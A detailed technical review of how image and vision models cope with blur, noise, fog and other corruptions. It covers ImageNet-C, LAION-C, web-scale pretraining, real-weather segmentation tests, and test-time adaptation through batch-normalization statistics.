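Pretraining on web images has lowered error on ImageNet-C more than any augmentation or change of architecture. The best combination of augmentations above brings a ResNet-50 to an mCE of about 51. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo et al., 2025) reports a score of 19.6, which appears to be an ordinary mCE, for a Meta network with 7 billion parameters. That corresponds to an average error of about 15% on corrupted images. The network's clean error is 11.6%, so corruption raises its error by only about 4 percentage points, compared with about 37 for the ResNet-50 of 2019.

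The web is also full of blurred, noisy and heavily compressed pictures, so these networks may have met ImageNet-C's corruptions during training.

### From hashtags to images alone

The first large gain came in 2019 from Facebook's weakly supervised ResNeXt networks. They were pretrained to predict the hashtags of Instagram photographs, then fine-tuned on ImageNet. The supervision is weak because the labels are whatever users typed. One of the smaller networks, the ResNeXt-101 mentioned above, had an mCE of 51.7. Emin Orhan measured an mCE of 45.7 for the largest.

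Google's Noisy Student lowered this to 28.3 in the same year. A teacher network trained on ImageNet first labels 300 million unlabelled photographs. A student network of the same size or larger then trains on these and on ImageNet, with its images distorted and random parts of the network switched off. The student becomes the next teacher, and the cycle repeats. The network has over 480 million parameters, according to a survey by Wang and colleagues. Because the method combines extra images, strong augmentation and a large network, it is unclear how much of the gain came from the extra images.

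OpenAI's CLIP (2021) replaced labels with captions. It trains an image network and a text network together on 400 million image–caption pairs, so that each image's embedding lies close to that of its own caption and far from those of other captions. Google's SigLIP 2 and Meta's Perception Encoder, both from 2025, also learn from image–text pairs and processed more than 40 billion of them during training.

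DINOv2 (2023) and DINOv3 are trained without labels or captions. The network learns to give matching outputs for different crops and altered copies of the same image, and to predict the features of hidden patches. The DINOv2 paper reports an mCE of 28.2 for its largest network, with the pretrained weights frozen and only a linear classifier trained on top, using ImageNet's training images.

Siméoni and colleagues ran the same kind of test on many pretrained networks. The table shows seven of them.

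| Network | Learns from | Clean accuracy (%) | Score on ImageNet-C (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3, 7 billion parameters | Images only | 88.4 | 19.6 |
| Perception Encoder (G) | Images and text | 89.3 | 22.7 |
| DINOv2 (g) | Images only | 87.3 | 24.1 |
| SigLIP 2 (g) | Images and text | 89.1 | 30.0 |
| Web-DINO, 7 billion parameters | Images only | 85.9 | 31.2 |
| EVA-CLIP, 18 billion parameters | Images and text | 87.9 | 33.0 |
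| Franca (g) | Images only | 84.8 | 40.0 |

DINOv2 scores 24.1 here and 28.2 in its developers' report. The larger input images here probably explain most of the difference. Siméoni and colleagues matched the number of patches per image instead of the number of pixels, so networks with 14-pixel patches received images 448 pixels wide and those with 16-pixel patches received 512. They also chose each linear classifier's settings using ImageNet's validation images, which are the images ImageNet-C corrupts. That gives every network a slight advantage but shouldn't change their order much.

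The ImageNet-C score improves with clean accuracy within each type of training, but not across types. SigLIP 2 is more accurate than DINOv3 on clean photographs but 10 points worse on ImageNet-C, and DINOv2 beats EVA-CLIP by 9 points despite lower clean accuracy. A likely reason is that the usual recipe for the DINO family trains on altered copies of each image, some of them blurred or recoloured, which teaches the network to ignore such changes. The Perception Encoder doesn't fit this pattern, since it learns from text and still comes second.

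### Data, objective or size?

The best networks in that table differ in data, training objective and size, so comparing networks that share one of these gives some idea of what matters.

Model size alone does not ensure a high score. Web-DINO and DINOv3 both have about 7 billion parameters and use only images for training, but their scores differ by 11.6 points. Web-DINO learned from uncurated data, while DINOv3 learned from an automatically curated selection of web images with some of ImageNet mixed in. Franca, which uses openly available datasets, scores 16 points lower than DINOv2 at the same nominal size. The training recipes also differ, so these comparisons suggest, but don't prove, that the choice of images matters.

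Wang and colleagues varied the pretraining data more systematically, testing published vision transformers, all fine-tuned on ImageNet, in one framework. WIT-400M, the dataset behind OpenAI's CLIP, has 400 million image-text pairs, and LAION-2B has about 2 billion. Some of the networks also trained on ImageNet-12k, a broader version of ImageNet with about 12,000 categories, between pretraining and fine-tuning. The table gives mCE.

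| Pretraining data | ViT-B (87 million parameters) | ViT-L (304 million) | ViT-H (632 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-21k | 61.8 | 39.7 | – |
| WIT-400M | 50.7 | 38.7 | – |
| WIT-400M, then ImageNet-12k | 46.8 | 35.2 | – |
| LAION-2B | 50.3 | 48.3 | 39.8 |
| LAION-2B, then ImageNet-12k | 46.0 | 40.0 | 35.8 |

Pretraining on the larger web dataset, which has five times as many images, brought no improvement. ViT-B does equally well with either web dataset, and ViT-L does almost 10 points worse with the larger one. Switching from ImageNet-21k to WIT-400M improves ViT-B by 11 points but ViT-L by only 1.

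Even those 11 points may be too many, because the ViT-B pretrained on ImageNet-21k has a clean accuracy 6.6 points below that of the equivalent weights Liu and colleagues tested. A similar doubt applies to the survey's finding that distillation beats fine-tuning. A distilled ResNet-50 had an mCE of 52.8, against 58.9 for a fine-tuned ResNet with 937 million parameters. But the fine-tuned network's clean accuracy was only 78.3%, about what Pinto and colleagues got from a large ResNet before correcting its preprocessing, so the fine-tuned network may have had the wrong input settings.

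For networks pretrained on web data, size helped more than extra images did. Moving from ViT-B to ViT-L lowers mCE by 12 points with WIT-400M, and from ViT-B to ViT-H by about 10 points with LAION-2B. But at its 512-pixel input size, the 7-billion-parameter DINOv3 needs about 14.5 trillion operations per image, 67 times as many as the ViT-B in the same family. Siméoni and colleagues therefore distilled it into smaller networks. The largest of these has 840 million parameters, and its clean accuracy is within half a point of the original's.

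The training objective had the largest effect in the survey. BEiT v2 hides some of an image's patches and trains a transformer to predict what they contain. After further training on ImageNet-21k, its two versions have mCEs of 37.5 and 28.6, compared with 61.8 and 39.7 for ordinary ViTs of the same sizes. The larger version is the most robust network in the survey, ahead of the ViT-H pretrained on LAION-2B. BEiT v2's prediction targets come from a tokeniser trained to reproduce CLIP's features, so the model indirectly learns some of what CLIP learned from 400 million web images.

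### When fine-tuning erodes robustness

A frozen network keeps whatever robustness it gained in pretraining. Fine-tuning adjusts all of its weights and usually gives higher clean accuracy, but the network may lose features that helped only with degraded images if the new training images don't require them. The VGG-16 that Vasiljevic and colleagues fine-tuned on strong defocus alone was an extreme case.

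Fine-tuning often begins with a randomly initialised final layer, which makes large errors at first. In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022), Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues argued that training corrects these errors partly by changing the good pretrained features in earlier layers, but only for the kind of image in the fine-tuning set. Across ten datasets, full fine-tuning was on average 2 points more accurate on familiar images than a linear classifier trained on the unchanged features, but 7 points less accurate on unfamiliar ones. Training the final layer first and then fine-tuning the whole network avoided most of the loss on unfamiliar images.

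The survey's figures suggest that the breadth of the fine-tuning data also matters. In all five pairs in the table above, adding an intermediate fine-tuning stage on ImageNet-12k lowered mCE by 3.5 to 8.3 points, while clean accuracy rose by less than one point. Fine-tuning on 12,000 categories may keep more of the pretrained features in use than fine-tuning on 1,000. But the extra stage also adds millions of labelled images, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of erosion.

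Averaging weights can recover some of the lost robustness. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, combine the network from before fine-tuning with the one from after it:

$$\theta_\alpha=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\mathrm{pretrained}}+\alpha\,\theta_{\mathrm{fine\text{-}tuned}}.$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the weights, and $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1. If a weight was 0.2 before fine-tuning and 0.6 after, then $\alpha=0.5$ sets it to 0.4. CLIP can already classify images before fine-tuning by comparing each image with a caption for each category, so the pretrained and fine-tuned networks have the same shape.

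Averaging the two networks' weights works here because one network started from the other and the weights between them also give good accuracy. Averaging unrelated networks would normally produce a useless one. The result is a single network, so it takes no longer to run than either original. Wortsman and colleagues reported accuracy 4 to 6 percentage points above earlier methods on five sets of unusual images derived from ImageNet, with slightly better clean accuracy. Those sets contain new photographs, sketches, renditions and difficult scenes, so the results are only indirect evidence about robustness to noise and blur.

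### Generalisation or exposure?

*LAION-C* argues that ImageNet-C no longer tests generalisation in models trained on web-scale data. It reports that searching the LAION dataset for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions and related terms easily turned up similar pictures in all four corruption families. Wang and colleagues raise the same concern about CLIP. On this view, a web-trained network handles blur because it has trained on blurred images, as Vasiljevic's fine-tuned VGG-16 had.

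Someone who needs a classifier for blurry photographs has no reason to care whether it learned to handle blur from blurry web images or generalized from sharp ones. The difference matters for predicting how the network will perform on a corruption absent from its training data, and for interpreting its benchmark score.

In the survey, the ViT-H pretrained on LAION-2B has an mCE 28 points below a ResNet-50's on ImageNet-C, 33 points below it on ImageNet-C-bar, and 20 points below it on ImageNet-3DCC. The checkerboards and sine waves in ImageNet-C-bar should be much less common on the web than JPEG damage, so if exposure to corrupted web images were the whole explanation, the advantage should shrink there, as many of the gains from augmentation did. Instead it is larger than on ImageNet-C. The two networks also differ in architecture and size, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of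 web images, but it is evidence against the idea that the robustness of such networks is narrow.

The evidence on changes of style, such as drawings in place of photographs, is mixed. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues retrained CLIP in 2023 after removing the LAION images that most resembled the test sets. Accuracy fell on some tests but stayed high overall, so close resemblance didn't explain most of CLIP's advantage. In 2024 the group removed whole styles from the training data, and much of the advantage disappeared. This suggests that a network needs some training examples of a style, though not near-copies of the test images. A comparable experiment for corruptions would be difficult because it would require finding and removing most of the blurred, noisy and compressed images among hundreds of millions, and mild JPEG damage is almost everywhere.

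### The six distortions of LAION-C

LAION-C avoids that problem by using distortions designed to be rare even in web-scale data. Each is also meant to test an ability that matters for recognising objects.

- **Mosaic** replaces each small tile of the picture with another photograph of similar average colour.
- **Glitched** shifts random blocks of the picture sideways and moves the colour channels apart.
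- **Vertical lines** redraws the picture as short, slanted line segments.
- **Geometric shapes** covers it with overlapping squares, circles and stars.
- **Stickers** pastes on patches, 16 pixels wide, from other photographs.
- **Luminance checkerboard** brightens and darkens alternate cells of a 14-by-14 grid.

Each distortion has five levels. Stickers, for example, hides 66% of the object with 100 patches at the first level and 92% with 1,200 at the fifth. The developers used 273 ImageNet validation photographs for each of 16 broad categories, such as dog, boat and chair, after removing ambiguous ones by hand. Applying six distortions at five levels gives 131,040 images. Random guessing would be right on about 6% of them.

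Scores vary widely across the 58 evaluated models. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet scored 19.9%, a ViT-H pretrained on LAION-2B scored 57.3%, and EVA-G, a very large transformer, scored 67.5%. The scores don't simply follow the amount of pretraining data. EVA-G and the runner-up, EVA-02-L (66.8%), learned to fill in hidden patches on only 30 and 38 million images, respectively, though like BEiT v2 they used features from CLIP-type networks as targets. A ViT-B pretrained on ImageNet-21k scored 47.1%, ahead of a ConvNeXt-B pretrained on LAION-2B at 42.3%.

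### Is LAION-C really unfamiliar to web-trained models?

Besides the picture search, the developers offer two measurements. One is the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares two sets of images through the features a network computes for them. If the features have averages $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ and covariance matrices $\Sigma_1$ and $\Sigma_2$, then

$$\mathrm{FID}=\lVert\mu_1-\mu_2\rVert^2+\mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\right).$$

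The covariance matrices describe how the features spread around their average, and $\mathrm{Tr}$ is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The distance from LAION, computed with CLIP features, was about 70 for LAION-C and about 40 for ImageNet-C.

This shows that LAION-C is further from typical web images, but it is weaker evidence that its distortions are new to the models. FID compares whole collections of images, and Mintun and colleagues found that a similar distance between averages predicted robustness poorly, because networks can learn from rare examples. Collages, photo mosaics and glitch art exist online. If they make up one in 100,000 images, they hardly affect the FID, but a dataset of 2 billion images would contain 20,000 of them. Part of each distance must come from content, since both benchmarks consist of ImageNet photographs and LAION doesn't. The FID between the undistorted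 photographs and LAION would show how large that part is.

The other measurement is difficulty. Strong models' scores bunch together near the top on a version of ImageNet-C with the same 16 categories, but spread out on LAION-C. LAION-C's developers take this as a sign that its corruptions are less familiar to the models. Difficulty is an imperfect sign of novelty, because a familiar corruption can be hard if it destroys enough of the picture. LAION-C is also hard partly by design, since its developers adjusted the severity levels until either people or a ViT-B did no better than chance at the highest one, which guaranteed low accuracy there.

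The LAION-C paper also reports a standard deviation of about 27 percentage points on LAION-C for nine models pretrained on LAION-2B, compared with about 10 on other benchmarks. It presents this as evidence that LAION-C separates models better. But the four such models with published averages all score between 36% and 58%, so most of the 27 points probably reflects differences between distortion types and severity levels.

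Models rank more similarly on ImageNet-C and LAION-C than the exposure argument might suggest. Among 40 models with at least 60% accuracy on ImageNet-C, the rank correlation between the two benchmarks (Kendall's $\tau$) was 0.66, which means that about 83% of model pairs come in the same order on both. If ImageNet-C scores reflected little but exposure, they should predict LAION-C scores much less well.

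### Can the distortions be solved at all?

To check that the distorted pictures still contain enough information, the developers fine-tuned the ViT-H on more than 336,000 distorted photographs from ImageNet's training set, as Vasiljevic and colleagues had done with blur. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over the five levels. The last two columns show the accuracy of the best person and of the best network without this fine-tuning on each distortion.

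| Distortion | ViT-H before | ViT-H after | Best person | Best network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 45.2 | 80.6 | 58.0 | 53.6 |
| Glitched | 69.8 | 96.8 | 78.7 | 78.2 |
| Vertical lines | 51.2 | 93.6 | 55.3 | 58.2 |
| Geometric shapes | 64.4 | 89.8 | 40.4 | 81.0 |
| Stickers | 24.6 | 67.4 | 35.7 | 53.4 |
| Luminance checkerboard | 88.2 | 97.8 | 63.4 | 98.6 |

Accuracy on undistorted photographs fell only slightly, from 99.8% to 99.2%. The largest gains came at the harshest levels, such as level 5 of vertical lines, where accuracy rose from 19.4% to 90.0%. The task is therefore mostly solvable. The exception is Stickers, where the fine-tuned network was still right only 14.3% of the time at level 5. Some of that level probably can't be solved.

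The figures for Geometric shapes and Stickers need some caution because the summary lists 64.4% and 24.6%, while the published scores for each level before fine-tuning average about 12% and 45%. For the other four distortions, the summary matches the averages.

### The human baseline

The developers recruited 20 students and excluded one who reported extreme tiredness. The other 19 completed 11,400 trials in a darkened booth. They saw each image for 2.5 seconds, then had 2 seconds to click on one of 16 icons, and earned a small bonus for each block of 60 images in which they did well enough. They practised on other distortions first so that they couldn't adapt to the test ones. The average person scored 47.0%, against 67.5% for the best network. The "best human observer" scored 55.2%, but each participant saw only two of the six distortions, so this figure averages the top scores from six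 groups of about six students, one group per distortion.

Networks beat people by the widest margins on corruptions that cover the object or change its brightness. People were slightly ahead of networks on Mosaic and level with them on Glitched. *LAION-C* suggests that networks do well on heavily covered pictures partly by using the visible background, for instance recognising a boat from the water around it. If so, some of their success on Stickers and Geometric shapes would be poor evidence of robust object recognition.

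The mistakes point the same way. Error consistency measures whether two observers fail on the same images:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of images that both observers get right or both get wrong, and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. Two observers who are each right 60% of the time would agree on 52% of images by chance. If they agree on 70%, $\kappa$ is 0.375. For networks compared with people, $\kappa$ was mostly 0.15 to 0.45, about the range that earlier studies found for older networks. The newer networks are more accurate, but their errors don't match people's errors much more closely.

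### Does an artificial benchmark matter in practice?

LAION-C tests classifiers on distortions such as mosaics of other photographs, which no camera produces, so a low score needn't worry anyone who runs a traffic camera. The benchmark is meant as a proxy for degradations that nobody has anticipated, which is reasonable because a web-trained model has probably already seen realistic corruptions. But LAION-C doesn't test whether accuracy on mosaics or stickers predicts accuracy on an unforeseen real fault, such as a failing sensor.

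LAION-C also has the weakness of any fixed list of distortions, which is that models can be trained on them. Fine-tuning on its distortions raises scores so much that its developers ask others not to train on them except for analysis, much as Hendrycks and Dietterich did for ImageNet-C. Its published scores stop with models from 2024, before SigLIP 2 and DINOv3. DINOv3's lead on ImageNet-C may therefore still be due to exposure to similar corruptions during training, especially as that training deliberately includes blurred copies.

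## Do synthetic corruptions predict failures on real photographs?

ImageNet-C alters finished photographs, whereas real degradation happens while the camera takes the picture. At night, for example, a camera keeps its shutter open longer, which blurs anything that moves, and amplifies a weak signal, which adds noise. Its software then smooths the noise and compresses the image. Each step affects the next, but ImageNet-C applies its 15 corruptions separately, to mostly clear photographs.

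A large advantage of software filters is that every corrupted copy has a clean original to compare it with. A real foggy photograph usually has no clear version, and it may also differ from clear photographs in place, subject or camera. Two early studies of real photographs reached opposite conclusions, largely because they tested different kinds of change.

### Two conflicting findings from 2020

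In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues evaluated 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions. Like the relative mCE, their measure of robustness corrects for the head start that high clean accuracy gives a model. They fitted a curve $\beta$ to 78 models trained without any special robustness method. For a given clean accuracy, $\beta$ gives the accuracy that such a model would reach on the harder test. The effective robustness of a model $f$ is how far it lies above the curve:

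$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{hard}}(f)-\beta\left(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{clean}}(f)\right).$$

Suppose that standard models with 80% clean accuracy typically score 70% on a harder test, and those with 90% typically score 82%. A model that scores 80% on clean images and 75% on the harder test has an effective robustness of 5 points. A model that scores 90% and 76% has an effective robustness of −6 points, although it gets more of the hard images right.

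A method can also raise effective robustness while lowering accuracy on every test, so Taori and colleagues checked whether accuracy on the hard test rose. On one test with neighbouring video frames, adversarially trained networks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, but adversarial training lowered the ResNet-50s' accuracy on those frames by 8.5 points.

The natural tests used unmodified images, including ImageNetV2 (the new photographs from Recht and colleagues), objects in unusual settings, video frames and deliberately difficult photographs. Among models with extra training data or a robustness method, effective robustness on corruptions had a correlation of 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2, so it explained about 6% of the variation in the latter. The other natural tests gave similar results. Some corruptions, such as brightness and Gaussian blur, predicted accuracy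 on new datasets better than others, but training on them didn't substantially improve effective robustness on those datasets.

ImageNetV2 is a weak test of this question, however, because its photographs are new but not degraded. Standard models also lie almost exactly on the fitted curve, and the largest effective robustness among the more accurate models was 2.1 points, so there was little variation for corruption scores to predict. Models vary more on ImageNet-R, which contains drawings and other renditions. There, Taori and colleagues found an effective robustness of 11.2 points for DeepAugment combined with AugMix.

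Hendrycks and colleagues tested a real corruption, blur, in the paper that introduced DeepAugment. They searched Flickr for ImageNet category names together with the word "blurry" and collected 1,000 photographs from 100 categories. *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021) reports that every method that helped on ImageNet-C also helped on these photographs, and that DeepAugment with AugMix had the lowest error. The table summarizes its findings on four kinds of method. The clothing photographs vary in the size, viewpoint, zoom and visibility of the garment, and the storefront photographs vary in country, year and camera.

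| Method | ImageNet-C | Real blur | Renditions | Clothing | Storefronts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger networks | Helps | Helps | Helps | No | – |
| Self-attention layers | Helps | Helps | No | No | – |
| Varied augmentation | Helps | Helps | Helps | No | No |
| Pretraining | Helps | Helps | No | No | – |

The agreement between the first two columns is good evidence that synthetic blur can substitute for real blur. But with only 1,000 photographs, an error rate near 50% is uncertain by about 3 points either way, so the test can't distinguish methods with similar error rates. It also covers only blur.

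The clothing and storefront results agree better with Taori and colleagues. Error on French storefronts was about double the error on North American ones for every augmentation tested, probably because French shops look different in ways that distorting pictures of North American shops doesn't reproduce.

Mintun and colleagues suggested that the two findings are compatible because robustness should carry over from a synthetic corruption to a real one when both affect a network's features similarly, but not otherwise. Their minimal sample distance is based on this idea. A defocus filter resembles real defocus, but none of the 15 corruptions resembles a sharp new photograph of a different teapot. Mintun and colleagues didn't test this explanation on real photographs.

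### Making corruptions more realistic

One response is to write better filters. *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation* describes 20 corruptions, most of which use the distance from the camera to each point in the scene. For fog, it uses the standard optical model

$$I(x)=R(x)\,t(x)+A\,(1-t(x)),\qquad t(x)=e^{-\beta d(x)}.$$

$R(x)$ is the clean pixel, $A$ is the light scattered by the fog, $d(x)$ is the distance to the scene, and $\beta$ now stands for the thickness of the fog. $t(x)$ is the share of the scene's light that reaches the camera. If $\beta$ is 0.03 per metre, a car 10 metres away keeps 74% of its contrast and a building 100 metres away keeps 5%. ImageNet-C's fog doesn't depend on distance, so it reduces the contrast of both equally, to 40% at its mildest setting.

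Blur also depends on distance. To imitate a camera focused on one part of the scene, the program splits the picture into layers by depth, blurs each layer according to its distance from the point of focus, and recombines them. For camera motion, it turns the picture into a cloud of points in space and renders the view from several positions along the camera's path. A second network fills in areas that the original photograph didn't show, and the program combines the views. Nearby objects smear more than distant ones, as in real photographs.

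ImageNet photographs don't include distances, so the program uses a depth-estimation network to predict them. This makes the method easy to apply, but errors in the predicted depth also cause errors in the blur and fog. The weaknesses these corruptions exposed correlated well with those exposed by photorealistic computer graphics. Those graphics are a more careful simulation, so the corruptions still need to be checked against real photographs.

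In *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, Baek, Park and colleagues (2024) photographed displayed images instead of corrupting them synthetically. Their testbed let them control the lighting and the camera's settings. The resulting dataset, ImageNet-ES, has 202,000 photographs. Because the testbed keeps the content fixed, a drop in accuracy comes from the lighting, the camera or the display.

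Training on real captures with varied lighting and camera settings, as well as on digital augmentations, made a model more robust on both ImageNet-ES and the software-generated corruptions of ImageNet-C. Baek and colleagues also found that choosing better camera settings could improve accuracy significantly without a larger model. A robot could do this by adjusting its exposure before taking the next picture. However, existing methods for flagging unfamiliar images could not handle these changes in lighting and settings.

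A picture on a display is flat, so when it is photographed, fog can't thicken with distance and an out-of-focus lens blurs the whole image about equally. In this respect ImageNet-ES is less realistic than the 3D corruptions, although its light and sensor noise are real. The screen and print experiments by Wei and colleagues, where synthetic corruptions helped predict individual failures, have the same limitation.

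### Segmentation in real fog, snow and darkness

Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, compared how software filters and real weather affect semantic segmentation, in which a model gives every pixel a category such as road, car or pedestrian. All the models had trained on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes photographed in ordinary weather in 50 cities in Germany and neighbouring countries.

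The researchers then ran two tests on each model. For the synthetic test, they applied the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions to the 500 Cityscapes validation images. They used only severity 3, because earlier work had found severity 1 too weak and severity 5 too strong for this kind of task. For the real test, they used ACDC, a set of driving images from similar scenes at night and in fog, rain and snow. They scored both tests by mean intersection over union (mIoU), which is the area where the predicted and true regions of a category overlap, divided by the total area the two regions cover, averaged over all categories.

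The researchers plotted each model's synthetic score against its real score and calculated the correlation. The paper lists 26 combinations of segmentation method and underlying image network for Cityscapes. The last column below gives an approximate 95% range for each correlation, assuming 26 independent models.

| Synthetic test | Real test | Correlation | Approximate range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 corruptions | ACDC | 0.759 | 0.53 to 0.89 |
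| Snow | Snow | 0.867 | 0.72 to 0.94 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 | 0.40 to 0.85 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 | −0.04 to 0.65 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 | −0.13 to 0.60 |

The true ranges are probably wider, because many of the models are different sizes of the same design. Even so, the gap between snow and fog is large. A model's synthetic snow score predicts its rank on real snow well, while its synthetic fog score may be almost no help in predicting its performance on real fog.

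The low figure for night is unsurprising because ImageNet-C's brightness corruption makes pictures lighter, not darker. Real night scenes also contain headlights, glare and sensor noise. The result is better evidence that ImageNet-C lacks a corruption resembling night than that software filters are weak in general.

The frost corruption tracked real fog better than synthetic fog did, although frost also ignores distance, since it only lays a partly transparent picture of frost over the image. Synthetic fog's lack of distance information therefore may not fully explain its poor match. Agnihotri and colleagues suggest that frost and real fog may look similar to the models. Synthetic snow tracked real snow closely, although people can easily tell the two apart. Mintun and colleagues' explanation fits both results only if similarity means similarity in a network's features. A corruption that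 looks realistic to a person may still be a poor test, so researchers need to measure how well it tracks the real condition.

Agnihotri and colleagues also found that each model's worst score over the 15 corruptions correlated with its score on ACDC slightly better than its average did. Two other accuracy measures gave correlations between 0.69 and 0.86. They concluded that synthetic corruptions are a reliable proxy for comparing models, and even that researchers need not photograph such conditions.

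That conclusion is too strong, for the reason Taori and colleagues gave in 2020. A model that segments clear streets well will tend to do better on both tests, which raises the correlation even if the corruptions themselves reveal nothing. If clean accuracy had a correlation of 0.7 with each score, for instance, the correlation left after removing its influence would be

$$\frac{0.759-0.7^2}{1-0.7^2}\approx 0.53.$$

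With 0.8 in place of 0.7, it would be 0.33. The published correlations use raw scores, so they don't show how much of the agreement comes from clean accuracy. This may not matter to a developer who only wants to pick the best model, but it matters a great deal to a researcher who wants to know whether a training method has made a model less sensitive to weather.

*SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025), a larger benchmark from the same University of Mannheim group, repeats the claim that synthetic corruptions can serve as a proxy for real ones. It covers 76 segmentation models and 61 object detectors, but tests the detectors only on synthetic corruptions, so its support for the claim comes from segmentation.

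### Motion and depth

Other vision systems estimate movement and distance. Optical flow estimates how each pixel moves between two video frames, stereo matching estimates distance by comparing two cameras' views, and scene flow combines the two to estimate movement in three dimensions. Filtering each frame separately is especially unrealistic for these tasks, because real raindrops fall through the scene and appear in both cameras' views.

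*RobustSpring* (Oei, Schmalfuss and colleagues, 2025) introduces 20 corruptions for such systems and applies them to Spring, a computer-generated set of stereo videos. Sixteen of them are consistent over time, between cameras or with depth, as appropriate. For example, rain, snow and fog follow the scene's geometry, and frost changes smoothly from frame to frame but forms a different pattern on each camera.

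Their score is the average distance, in pixels, between a model's predictions on the clean and corrupted videos:

$$R=\frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{i\in\Omega}\left\lVert f_i(I)-f_i(I^c)\right\rVert.$$

Here $\Omega$ is the set of pixels, and $f_i$ is the prediction at pixel $i$ for the clean frames $I$ or the corrupted frames $I^c$. As with the flip rate, a model that always gives the same answer gets a perfect score, so Oei and colleagues report accuracy separately.

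Researchers tested 17 models. Rain and snow harmed optical flow most, and colour changes had little effect. The models' ranking depends heavily on how one combines results across corruptions. FlowNet2, an older optical-flow network, ranks eighth of nine by average score but third by median, because rain shifted its predictions by 64 pixels on average while most other corruptions shifted them by less than 3. It was also among the most stable under noise.

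To check the benchmark against real images, Oei and colleagues selected the 10% of frames with the most estimated noise from KITTI, a set of driving videos. These frames have no clean versions, so the researchers compared each model's accuracy on them with its accuracy on the less noisy frames, and divided the difference by the model's clean error. Models that were relatively stable under synthetic noise also did relatively well on the noisy frames. The exception was FlowFormer, which did better on KITTI than expected from its synthetic score, possibly because it was trained on KITTI.

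This check supports a narrower claim than the paper's statement that its results indicate real-world robustness. It covers only the effect of noise on optical flow. The comparison can't rule out that noisy frames are also darker or show different scenes. The check includes no real rain or snow, the corruptions that hurt optical flow most.

### When the proxy is good enough

Synthetic corruptions are a reasonable basis for choosing between classifiers for blurred photographs, between segmentation models for snowy roads and, more tentatively, between optical-flow models for noisy cameras. The current filters are a poor basis for choosing a segmentation model for fog or night driving, and they give little information about how models will handle new places, viewpoints or objects. All the favourable results concern how models rank, not how large their errors are. A model that loses 10 points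 on synthetic snow might lose 5 or 25 on a real road, so measuring the actual error rate requires testing on photographs from the place where the system will run.

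## Can a model adapt to a corruption after deployment?

ImageNet-C tests a network on each corrupted image without letting it adapt to the others. But a camera in fog takes thousands of foggy pictures in a row, and a dirty lens on a factory line degrades every image in much the same way. In *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020) argued that the benchmark therefore underestimates robustness in many uses, though not in all. They let the network adjust to the unlabelled images it receives, an approach now called test-time adaptation.

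### Correcting the stored statistics

Many convolutional networks, including ResNet-50, contain batch normalization layers. Such a layer works on one feature map at a time, meaning one filter's responses $z$ at every position in the image. It computes

$$z'=\gamma\,\frac{z-\mu}{\sigma}+\beta,$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the map's mean and standard deviation, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are a scale and a shift that the network learns. The division keeps the values that reach later layers in a steady range. During training, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ come from the current batch, the group of images that the network processes together. The network also keeps a running average of them, and it uses these stored values once training ends.

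A corruption changes a layer's responses but not its stored mean and standard deviation. For example, a feature map might have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 on clean photographs, and fog might lower these to 1 and 0.4. A response of 1.4 would then be strong for a foggy image, at one standard deviation above the foggy mean. But the layer would still use the clean statistics, normalize the response to $(1.4-2)/1=-0.6$, which is weak, and pass this incorrect value to the later layers.

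The correction is to measure the mean $\mu_t$ and variance $\sigma_t^2$ on $n$ incoming images and blend them with the stored values $\mu_s$ and $\sigma_s^2$:

$$\bar\mu=(1-w)\,\mu_s+w\,\mu_t,\qquad \bar\sigma^2=(1-w)\,\sigma_s^2+w\,\sigma_t^2,\qquad w=\frac{n}{N+n}.$$

Here $w$ is the weight of the incoming images, and $N$ is the number of images the stored values count as. With $N=16$, the response of 1.4 becomes −0.31 after 8 foggy images and +0.35 after 64. If $N$ is 0, the new statistics completely replace the old ones and the response becomes +1, the correct value.

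Schneider and colleagues lowered a ResNet-50's mCE from 76.7 to 62.2 with this correction alone, without changing any learned weight. That result used all 50,000 images of each corruption and severity. With eight images the mCE was 65.0, and with one it was 71.4. One image can help because each feature map has many positions to average over. The correction improved all 25 standard ImageNet networks they tried, often by about 10 points. *Evaluating Prediction-Time Batch Normalization for Robustness under Covariate Shift* (2020) independently proposed much the same method.

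The result also implies that much of the lost accuracy comes from features that survive the corruption but reach later layers on the wrong scale. If noise and fog destroyed the features that a network relies on, new means and variances couldn't restore its accuracy. Other explanations could still account for much of the remaining mCE of 62.2.

Schneider and colleagues found that the distance between stored and new statistics, averaged over layers, correlated with the network's error. Within one type of corruption, a straight-line fit predicted accuracy to within 1 or 2 points without any labels. A line fitted on one corruption missed by 5 to 15 points on others in the same family, so the distance is only a rough warning sign for a deployed system.

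### Learning from the network's own predictions

Correcting the statistics leaves the scale $\gamma$ and shift $\beta$ as they were. Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, adjust these as well. Incoming images have no labels, so their method, TENT, can't measure its error and instead minimises the entropy of the network's predictions,

$$H=-\sum_c p_c\log p_c,$$

where $p_c$ is the probability that the network gives to category $c$. Entropy is zero when one category gets all the probability. With three categories, the prediction (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) has an entropy of 0.80 and (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) has 0.39. The motivation is that confident predictions are more often right, even on corrupted images.

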